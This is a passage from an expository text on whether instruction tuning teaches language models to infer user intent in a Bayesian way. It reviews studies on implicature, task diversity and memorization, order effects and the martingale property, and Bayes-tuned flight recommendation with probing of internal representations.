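However, these models also differ in size and pretraining, and OpenAI has not published how it trained its own. Two Cohere models provide a cleaner comparison because one is an instruction-tuned version of the other. With no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 58.5% and the tuned one 60.2%. With one example they scored 63.0% and 72.8%, and with five, 65.1% and 75.4%. Randomizing the examples' labels did not lower the tuned model's score, so for that model the examples mainly clarified that the answer should be yes or no. Once the format was clear, the tuned model led by about ten points. This is the study's best evidence that tuning improves the inference itself, since merely expecting requests to be answered wouldn't obviously help a model work out what Juan meant.

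Some of the remaining errors came from answering without reasoning first. In one exchange, a person asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six prompt templates, even with five examples. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it got the exchange right with five of the six templates, and its overall score rose from 82.0% to 86.5%. Evidently, an amortized answer can miss an implication that the model would find by working through the individual case.

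Newer base models score higher than older ones. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without examples and found that the OLMo 2 base models scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion. The smaller one roughly matches text-davinci-001 without any instruction tuning, though newer base models especially may have seen instruction data in pretraining. Ruis and colleagues had suggested that pretraining alone might eventually produce the ability at a much larger scale, but it appeared in models far smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

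Yu and colleagues also tested models at successive stages of training. They used GPT-4o to generate pairs of replies that say roughly the same thing for different purposes, such as a candid and a sarcastic reply to a question about going to the gym. They kept only the pairs that three team members approved. The models had to explain the intention behind a reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the alternative, and GPT-4.1 judged the explanations. After supervised instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 beat its base model in 73.7% of comparisons with 8 billion parameters and 61.3% with 70 billion. For OLMo 2, the figure was 73.1% with 7 billion parameters but 43.2% with 32 billion, where the base model did better. In both families, tuning helped less in the larger model, as we would expect if larger models learn more of the inference during pretraining and leave less for instruction pairs to teach.

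However, the judge read written explanations, so some of the benefit may come from clearer writing. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It improved on supervised tuning in all six models tested, and in four of them the margin was larger than supervised tuning's margin over the base model. The log-loss argument does not cover anything DPO teaches about intent.

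### Separating the prior from the knowledge

Arora and colleagues tried to measure whether tuning changes the prior or what the model knows about each task. Their method tracks how a model's predictions improve as the prompt fills with examples of one task. After $n$ examples, their Bayesian model gives the next one the probability

$$p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

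Here $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of the task in the examples and $\rho^-$ that of the alternatives. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of an example under each, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. If tuning lowers only the prior, the curve starts lower but eventually rises to the same ceiling, $P^+$. If tuning damages knowledge of the task, the ceiling falls. Suppose $P^+$ is 0.8, $P^-$ is 0.2 and $K$ is 1. Cutting the prior from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the starting probability from 0.50 to 0.21, but after five examples it lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.75.

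The team trained small transformers on five GINC concepts and then tuned them on just one. Small amounts of tuning strongly changed the fitted prior but not the models' knowledge of each concept. With more tuning, the models began to lose knowledge of the other four. Larger models needed more tuning before their priors changed. DPO disrupted the models' knowledge more, and lowered the probabilities within the concept it was supposed to favour. In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour that tuning had made less likely returned once the prompt contained enough examples of it, which again suggests that tuning changed the prior.

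But these fitted "priors" are meaningful only if the formula describes how the models behave. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the formula's average error was 0.163, within the range of 0.160 to 0.168 for three formulas with no Bayesian content. On the synthetic data, the Bayesian formula extrapolated best from the first 5% of a curve, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave, but don't claim to have proved it.

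The tasks in these experiments are also much coarser than user intents. A model's predictions can shift toward a different kind of text without changing how the model interprets the wording of a request, and the fitted curves don't measure that interpretation.

### How far both accounts can hold

In the running example, suppose we tune a network on the responses meant for all 100,000 simulated users, without their requests. It can learn the priors, since 60% of the responses are half-length texts, 38% are single sentences and 2% are deletions. It needs pretraining or complete request-response pairs to learn the likelihoods, for example that someone who wants a half-length text is 2.5 times as likely to type "Make this shorter" as someone who wants a summary.

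For common requests, pretraining probably teaches most of the inference. The web contains many requests in ordinary words followed by what the person wanted, which would explain why a thousand responses can turn a base model into a serviceable assistant. Complete pairs should matter more when a request contains several exact requirements, as An and colleagues found, or when the tuning data use words differently from the web. We could test the second case by tuning a model on pairs in which "Make this shorter" always means deleting the marked passages, then checking whether the new meaning carries over to "Cut this down". Response tuning on the same data would be the control.

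The log-loss derivation is compatible with both accounts, because the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the pairs depends only on the distribution they come from. Pretraining affects how close a limited amount of tuning gets to that predictor. As the number of pairs grows, the network's answers should move from what it learned in pretraining toward the posterior implied by the tuning data. At least in today's base models, the pairs seem mostly to redirect and refine an inference the network can already make, so the claim that they teach it to infer intent is too strong. The prior behind an assistant's guess probably combines the habits of people who wrote the web with those of people who wrote the tuning data.

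## Tests of whether trained networks predict as Bayes' rule says

Researchers can measure how close trained networks come to the ideal predictor only on problems with a known ideal answer, which rules out most everyday requests. Mikulik and colleagues found a near-perfect match on problems with coins and levers, but they trained their networks with new hidden parameters in every episode. An instruction dataset contains a fixed collection of intents, and an assistant's users will have others. A test closer to the assistant's situation trains a network on a limited set of tasks and then gives it new ones.

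### Networks trained on a limited set of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$, which is a latent variable like a user's intent. Each input $\mathbf{x}$ is another list of eight numbers, and the target is $y = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 examples from one task, and a small transformer predicts each target from its input and the earlier examples.

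Before training, the team drew $M$ tasks at random from a normal distribution. The network trained only on those tasks, but with fresh inputs and noise in every sequence. Training minimized squared error, for which the ideal prediction is the posterior predictive mean. The team compared the network with two exact Bayesian calculations that differ only in their priors.

The *memorizing* estimator assumes that the current task is one of the $M$ training tasks, all equally likely beforehand. It estimates $\mathbf{w}$ as a weighted average of them:

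$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{x}_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $p_i$ is the posterior probability of training task $i$ given the examples so far. *Ridge regression* instead allows any $\mathbf{w}$, and its prior is the normal distribution from which the tasks came:

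$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$$

The rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the example inputs, and $\mathbf{y}$ lists their targets.

Suppose the only training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and a new task has $w = 0.4$. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.4$, the memorizing estimate is 0.92 and the ridge estimate is 0.32. After ten such examples, the memorizing estimator puts almost all its probability on $w = 1$, while the ridge estimate is 0.39. More examples push the memorizing estimator further toward the wrong answer because its prior gives $w = 0.4$ a probability of zero.

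With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched the memorizing estimator's. The network did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its error gradually approached ridge regression's. With $2^{15}$ tasks (about 33,000), it matched ridge regression even on tasks midway between two training tasks, where the memorizing estimator still did poorly.

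Raventós and colleagues locate a *task-diversity threshold* between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks by training the network on more sequences from the same tasks. Below the threshold, the extra training moved its predictions toward the memorizing estimator, as we would expect if training gradually finds the minimum of the loss. Above the threshold, it moved them toward ridge regression, even though the memorizing estimator has a lower loss on the training tasks. The network had plenty of opportunity to learn the individual tasks, since a standard run used 128 million sequences, or nearly 8,000 per task at $2^{14}$ tasks.

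The network did better on new tasks than even a blurred version of the memorizing estimator, so imprecise memorization probably doesn't explain its performance. To make the blurred version, the team replaced each training task with a small normal distribution around it and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold is specific to the experiment. It rose to roughly $2^{15}$ with 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ with 32, and a smaller network had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. It isn't clear how to count tasks in instruction data. For example, cutting a text to half its length and cutting it to a third could be two intents or one. Raventós and colleagues mention instruction tuning as a case where the available data cover only a few of the domains in which people want help, but don't estimate a threshold for language.

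### Whether "non-Bayesian" is the right word

The word "non-Bayesian" in their title means that, above the threshold, the network departs from the Bayesian estimator whose prior is the list of training tasks. Ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian calculation, but with a broader prior. The ideal estimator depends on what $P$ stands for in the log-loss derivation. It is the memorizing estimator if $P$ covers only new examples of the same $M$ tasks, and ridge regression if $P$ also covers new tasks from the same source.

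An assistant needs the broader kind of prior because some users will want things that nobody in the dataset wanted. The experiment suggests that training can produce one even though the training loss doesn't directly reward it. But the training tasks in the experiment were a random sample from the broader prior, which made it the correct one. An instruction dataset is not a random sample of what users want, so a network that generalizes beyond the intents in its dataset could still have a distorted prior.

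In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training leads a network to memorize or to generalize. They trained transformers on regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. In each case they compared the network with a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, which for regression is ridge regression. With few training tasks, the networks ended up close to the memorizing predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized at first and began to memorize after more training.

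The explanation treats training as a choice between two hypotheses. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. After an amount of training $N$, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average training loss and $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly the network learns from data. The network's prediction is then a mixture, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing predictor and the rest on the generalizing one.

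Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence for memorizing, so the network generalizes. That evidence keeps accumulating, but more and more slowly. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.5$ and a penalty of 100, the two strategies reach equal weight after 40,000 steps. If more tasks raise the penalty to 200, the crossover moves to 160,000 steps. Adding tasks also shrinks the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, which delays the crossover further. If that advantage nearly vanishes, the network may generalize throughout training.

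Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs, then fitted three constants to the networks' predictions. On average, the fitted formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, including those from training conditions left out of the fit. In three of the classification conditions, however, the compressed sizes gave the wrong result, and the team corrected it by hand, multiplying the generalizing predictor's complexity by five. The test also covers only sequences from the training tasks.

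On this account, a network above Raventós and colleagues' threshold would still memorize eventually. In Wurgaft and colleagues' runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorizing one faster. They take this to refute the claim that more training only favours generalization. However, those runs used far fewer than $2^{14}$ tasks, a different network and a different training schedule, and the earlier claim concerned only distance from ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues extended some runs of their smaller network to two million steps and did not see the threshold move. Neither study rules out memorization after much longer training.

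The two teams also disagree about terminology. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask under what assumptions a network is Bayesian, and they conclude that their networks are approximately Bayesian, assuming slow learning from data and a preference for simple solutions. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that the networks are Bayesian, because many kinds of behaviour will count as Bayesian if we can choose the prior after seeing the behaviour. The formula partly avoids this problem because it predicts in advance when the network will switch.

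These results suggest that the number of distinct intents matters in instruction tuning, as well as the number of examples. Below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the regression networks worse at new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorized more. Large models tuned for a long time on a narrow range of requests may therefore treat an unfamiliar request as the nearest familiar one, although neither study tested this in language.

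### Longer inputs and harder inferences

A Bayesian program applies the same rule however much evidence it receives, whereas a neural network has been trained only on inputs up to a certain length. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested both kinds of predictor on tosses of a coin whose bias changes at unannounced moments, so the predictor has to infer both the current bias and when it last changed. The team generated the changes using two rules, each of which has an exact Bayesian prediction algorithm, and trained recurrent networks and transformers on sequences of 256 tosses.

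On new sequences of the same length, the best networks nearly matched the exact algorithms. The team then tested them on coins that changed according to a different rule. The networks trained under one of the original rules performed about as well as the exact algorithm for that rule, which was wrong for the new coins. This is good evidence that they had learned the prior in their training data, along with the errors it causes on other data.

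On sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, every type of network fell further behind the exact algorithm as the length increased, though the decline was gradual and the predictions remained reasonably good. Genewein and colleagues call this decline a signature of learned amortized inference. Part of it occurred because the likely moments of change in this test depend on the length of the sequence, so longer sequences also had a slightly different prior. A network that matches the exact algorithm on inputs of ordinary length may not match it on much longer ones.

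In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed tests, which they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, to rule out memorization altogether. Each is a small problem with a known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorize. In one, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. After the prompt reveals some of the pairs, the ideal prediction for a new input gives equal probability to every remaining output. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such codes, and training used 100,000. The predictions of a transformer with 2.7 million parameters differed from the exact answer by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.0008 nats, the unit of the log loss.

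Another wind tunnel uses a newly generated hidden Markov model for each sequence and includes its probabilities in the prompt. The transformer's average divergence was 0.0001 nats, and networks without attention or memory did worse by orders of magnitude on such tasks. When networks had to look up items from a list of 16 pairs, a transformer was right every time, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.5%, which is about chance. Some of these networks fell far short of the theoretical optimum, although it was the same for all of them.

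The matches are very precise, but the ideal rule for the secret code is simply to exclude the outputs already used and divide the probability evenly among the rest. In the Markov task, the prompt supplies the kind of probabilities that an assistant would have to learn from data, such as how often users with a given intent choose a given wording. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to eliminating hypotheses and tracking a changing hidden state, and exclude Bayesian selection among models in general. The Markov task is the better analogy for inferring intent, because an assistant has to weigh alternatives that remain possible, such as whether the user wants a half-length text or a summary.

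### The martingale property

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model trained on the web, but researchers can check whether its predictions are consistent with some prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) bases such a check on the *martingale property*, which requires the current prediction to equal the expected value of the next one.

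Take a coin with a uniform prior on its bias. After three heads and one tail, the probability of heads is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. If the next toss is heads, the prediction rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 4/7. The expected prediction is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The next toss will change the prediction, but the expected change is zero. If the estimate were expected to rise, it should already be higher. Suppose a language model also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.80 after heads and 0.60 after tails. Its expected next prediction is 0.73, so if the model generates tosses that are then added to its input, its predictions will tend to drift toward heads without any new information about the coin.

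In general, after $n$ observations, the model must give the same probability to an outcome at the next position as at any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

This requirement applies to *exchangeable* data, meaning data whose order carries no information. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a model's probabilities for sequences of any length don't depend on the order of the items, then its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some latent variable and some prior. The martingale property is a weaker condition than this order-independence, so a model that fails it can't be Bayesian on such data. Passing proves much less, because a predictor that always gives heads a probability of one half also passes, although it never learns anything.

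Falck and colleagues use the example of a drug trial to explain why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the rest, to help the company decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for patient 51 can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

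Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on synthetic data with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models satisfied the property when they generated short continuations, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian predictor's would. The researchers conclude that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The models are old, but the objection concerns transformers in general, which read examples in order and often change their predictions when the order changes.

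### How much the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction. They reply that training rewards low log loss, and that a model can violate the property while adding very little to that loss. As in the log-loss derivation, the expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal prediction.

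To measure the cost of order effects, let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all the orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The term $J$ is the extra loss from using a single arbitrary order instead of the average. In the coin example, suppose a model gives heads a probability of 75% when it reads the four tosses in one order and about 58% in another. These predictions average to the correct two thirds, so the first term is zero and all of the extra loss is $J$, about 0.016 nats. The ideal predictor has an expected loss of 0.637 nats on this toss, so the 17-point difference between orders raises the loss by only 2.5%, even though it would look like a serious inconsistency to a user.

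Chlon and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models with exact Bayesian predictions for sequences of random symbols. With 256 symbols in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's extra loss was 0.020 bits when there were two possible symbols and 0.039 bits when there were four. Both figures were roughly half as large for the 14-billion-parameter model. Before scoring, the team mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each prediction to avoid extreme values.

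Long prompts make for an easy test, however. After 256 symbols, simply predicting the observed frequencies gives nearly the same answer as Bayes' rule. The team therefore also tested shorter prompts, this time averaging the model's predictions over several orders:

| Symbols in the prompt | Divergence from Bayes, two possible symbols (bits) | Divergence from Bayes, four possible symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
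| 4 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

*Results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from Chlon and colleagues.*

On short prompts, the model was clearly closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies, mainly because it left some probability for symbols that had not yet appeared. But with an alphabet of four symbols, its divergence from the Bayesian prediction was over 20 times as large when the prompt had four symbols as when it had 256. A request like "Make this shorter" is more like the short prompts. The experiments also can't identify the model's prior precisely, because its predictions fitted two common Bayesian priors about equally well, and neither fitted consistently better.

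The same team looked inside the 7-billion-parameter model for the count of each symbol. They ran the model on two prompts with different counts and copied a small part of its activations from the first run into the second. This moved the second run's prediction 85 to 88% of the way to the first's, whereas copying randomly chosen parts of the same size had almost no effect. So the model uses the counts it represents, at least for coin-like sequences. This is evidence about how the model computes its predictions, not only about whether they match Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that the model combines the counts with a prior as the rule prescribes.

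### What order effects refute

Order effects show that language models don't exactly compute a posterior predictive distribution on exchangeable data, but training may still bring their predictions close to it. The account of instruction tuning needs only this approximate claim, which has no content unless someone measures the error. The size of the error varies. On 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's loss by 0.002 nats and didn't significantly change its accuracy. When the model answered factual questions from a set of evidence passages, averaging over the passages' order lowered its loss by 0.104 nats per token. The reduction was about a tenth as large for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

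A model's predictions should depend on order when the order carries meaning. "Translate this, then shorten it" may call for a different result from the same instructions reversed, and a user's latest message often replaces an earlier one. A model that ignored order would therefore be worse at conversation, although it would follow Bayes' rule more closely on coin flips, where order is irrelevant. Chlon and colleagues illustrated this by changing the position information that the Qwen model receives with each example. When order was irrelevant, removing most of that information reduced the variation between orders by a factor of 21 and raised the loss slightly. When the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

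Researchers could run a version of the martingale test on intent. In the running example, the ideal assistant gives a half-length text a probability of 0.777. If it asks whether a single sentence would do, and users always answer truthfully, the answer will be yes with probability 0.197, which rules out the half-length text, and no with probability 0.803, which raises its probability to 0.968. The average is still 0.777. A tester could have a language model generate the user's answer many times, record its next prediction each time, and check whether the average matches its original prediction. A consistent drift would mean that the model treats its own guesses as information about the user. The test wouldn't require knowing what real users want, so a model whose prior fits them badly could still pass.

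## Tests on inferring a user's preferences

To check whether a model infers the right things about a user, researchers have to know what the user wants, as they do with simulated users. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) adapts Lin and colleagues' flight-booking task to compare a language model's recommendations with exact Bayesian ones. This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the argument directly.

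### Five rounds with an unknown traveller

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. Each simulated user has a list of four weights, $\theta$, one for each of these features, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0. A user scores each flight by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, then chooses the flight with the highest score.

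In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user preferred. The users never described their preferences, so their preference weights were a latent variable that the assistant could infer only from their choices. After each round, the team tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. Random recommendations would match the user's choice a third of the time.

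The ideal Bayesian assistant is a short program. It starts with the same probability for all 624 lists of weights. After each round, it discards every list that would have led to a different choice:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{a user with weights } \theta \text{ would choose } c_i\big]$$

Here $D$ is the record of the rounds so far and $c_i$ is the user's choice in round $i$. The likelihood $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The program averages the remaining lists and recommends the flight that scores highest on the average weights, which is the one with the highest expected utility. Its recommendation matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

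The team tested eight instruction-tuned models, all since superseded. Most barely improved after the first round. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 37% after both one round and five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the best model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, went from 45% to 58%. People did only moderately well in the assistant's role. The 720 participants, each paired with one of 48 simulated users, went from 39% to 47%.

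Gemma did no better when the team asked it to reason step by step, wrote the flights as plain numbers, or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. Its base version scored about the same, so general instruction tuning had not taught it to infer a new user's tastes from their choices. Gemma scored only 38% even with the ideal assistant's posterior written into the prompt, so it evidently had trouble both inferring preferences and using them.

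The untuned models looked much better with real travellers. The team asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose flights. The models predicted those choices well from the start but didn't improve with experience. In Bayesian terms, they had a serviceable prior and hardly updated it. Most people like cheap flights, so a model that assumes this will often be right. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the untuned models as falling back on simple heuristics of this kind. When the team kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those of a real participant, Gemma's score rose from 37% to about 60%.

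### Oracle tuning and Bayes tuning

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on simulated conversations, ten for each of the 624 users. In *oracle tuning*, the assistant in the training conversations always recommends the flight the user will choose. In *Bayes tuning*, it makes the same recommendations as the ideal Bayesian assistant, which are often wrong in the early rounds. Both methods used the standard log loss, applied only to the assistant's words. The team also tested the tuned models on hotels and on a shopping task with real product descriptions, neither of which appeared in the tuning data.

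| Task | Model | Untuned | Oracle tuning | Bayes tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
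| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

*Share of recommendations that matched the user's choice after five rounds, from Qiu and colleagues.*

Both kinds of tuning taught the models to keep improving from round to round, and Bayes tuning was more effective. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so success there is a modest form of transfer. Shopping is harder because a user might want a machine-washable shirt or a bed with drawers, and nobody can list all such preferences for an exact Bayesian program. Models tuned directly on shopping data scored 81 to 84%. The flight-tuned models scored lower but beat the untuned ones, so they had learned something more general than facts about flights. Qwen's three-point advantage from Bayes tuning on the shopping task was not statistically significant.

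With real people, the Bayes-tuned models outperformed even the ideal assistant they had learned to imitate. That assistant is ideal only if users always choose according to their preferences, as its likelihood requires, and the participants' choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. A single careless choice can make the assistant permanently rule out the user's true weights. Bayes-tuned Gemma also outperformed the assistant in simulations where users chose a wrong flight 10 to 60% of the time.

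### Why the true answers taught less

Ordinary instruction tuning resembles oracle tuning, at least when the recorded response is what the user wanted. Oracle tuning produced the less Bayesian models, even though it should work according to the log-loss derivation, because its optimum is the posterior predictive distribution. This is the probability, given the conversation so far, that this user would choose each flight.

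One possible reason is that the two methods aim at different targets, because the flight with the highest expected utility need not be the user's likeliest favourite. Suppose the evidence leaves two possibilities. With probability 0.55 the user cares only about price, and with probability 0.45 only about duration. Flight A is the cheapest but slow, flight B is the quickest but expensive, and flight C is fairly good on both counts:

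| Flight | Cheapness | Speed | Expected utility | Probability of being the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ideal assistant recommends C, which neither kind of user would choose. A perfectly oracle-tuned network would assign a probability of 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B. If it recommended A, the more likely option, it would match the user's choice 55% of the time.

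This difference can explain why an oracle-tuned model sometimes disagrees with the ideal assistant, but not why it is less accurate. Accuracy here means matching the user's choice, and no assistant with the same information can beat one that always picks the most likely favourite. The ideal assistant is not strictly an upper bound on this measure, although Qiu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on performance. An oracle-tuned network at the minimum of its loss would score at least 81% after five rounds. Gemma scored 61%, so oracle tuning must have stopped well short of the minimum.

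Noisy targets may have limited oracle tuning. After one round, the ideal assistant's best guess is wrong 42% of the time, so two users with identical histories often make different choices next. Oracle tuning trains the network on these conflicting choices one at a time, so it has to learn the average from them, whereas Bayes tuning trains it on recommendations that already take the average into account.

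Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the ideal assistant's mistakes prevent the network from overfitting. They repeated oracle tuning with a random wrong flight as the target 40% of the time, roughly the ideal assistant's error rate. Gemma's accuracy fell to 45%, so mistakes alone don't help.

That control also tells us something about the noise explanation. If a flight has probability $p$ of being the user's choice, its probability of being the corrupted target is

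$$0.6\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4\,p$$

because each wrong flight becomes the target 20% of the time. This rises with $p$, so the likeliest flight is still the likeliest target, and a network at the minimum of the new loss would recommend exactly the same flights as before. In practice, the extra noise cost Gemma 16 points. With this amount of training, noisy targets clearly do a lot of damage.

If noise were the whole problem, more data should help, since random errors average out. The team reports that fine-tuning on more examples brought no significant improvement, but gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether it tried this with oracle tuning. The main runs trained each model for one pass over 6,240 conversations, so limited data remains a plausible part of the explanation.

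Bayes tuning beat oracle tuning even when the ideal assistant had the wrong prior. The original prior was uniform, which matched the simulated users exactly, so the team also tested two wrong priors. Accuracy fell from 76% to 71% with a prior taken from untuned Gemma's own answers about what travellers like, and to 66% with the opposite prior. Oracle tuning reached 61%.

Another possible explanation, which these controls don't isolate, is that the oracle-tuned model never sees a correction during training, because an oracle assistant is never wrong. At test time its early recommendations are often wrong, so its prompt fills with corrections unlike anything in its training data. The log-loss derivation gives no guarantee for such prompts. The noisy control presumably did include corrections, but it also corrupted the targets. A cleaner experiment would keep the ideal assistant's recommendations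 in the conversation history and train only on the user's true choice in the final round.

These results don't contradict the derivation, but they show that the amortization gap can be large even in a toy problem with 624 possible users. A general assistant trains on far more examples, but their intents are also far more varied. The number of examples per intent, and how noisy they are, may matter more than the total.

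### Looking inside the tuned models

Matching an ideal assistant's recommendations doesn't show how a network arrives at them. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the same tuned models, mainly Gemma. It sets four increasingly difficult requirements: the model must act like the ideal assistant, represent the same probabilities internally, use those representations when it recommends a flight, and turn them into a choice using expected utility.

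In the fifth round, the Bayes-tuned model made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-tuned model and about a third, which is chance, for the untuned one. This result bears only on the weakest of the three readings of "approximates posterior inference", the one about outputs. Some of the gap between the two tuned models may reflect the different targets of their tuning methods. When the models disagreed with the ideal assistant, the Bayes-tuned one made more sensible mistakes, giving the assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-tuned model.

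Reordering the first four rounds did not significantly change either tuned model's rate of agreement. That is encouraging after the failed martingale tests, but individual recommendations could have changed without affecting the average.

To test for internal representations, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. From the middle layers onward, the probes could recover the posterior over the user's weights after four rounds. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal assistant's posterior was 0.25 for the Bayes-tuned model and 0.40 for the oracle-tuned one. A uniform guess would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the untuned model did about as badly. This is stronger evidence than Mikulik and colleagues' memory comparison, in which untrained networks did almost as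 well as trained ones, because here the tuning itself must have made the information readable.

This still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In fact, how well a probe recovered the posterior in a given conversation did not predict how closely the model's output matched the ideal assistant's. To test whether the model uses the information, the team averaged the activations from 500 conversations that gave the strongest evidence of a preference, such as a liking for short flights. They did this for each feature and direction, then blended the average into the model's activations during a new conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens. If the model uses its representation of the user's preferences, its recommendation should change if and only if the same edit would change the ideal assistant's.

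The score averages the success rates on those two kinds of case, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.50. The Bayes-tuned model scored 0.77 and the oracle-tuned one 0.52, while random edits of the same size had almost no effect. This is the best evidence for the second reading, about internal quantities. However, the team chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-tuned model, so the oracle-tuned model may use its representations at layers or tokens that weren't edited. The effect was also smaller in Llama and close to zero in Qwen.

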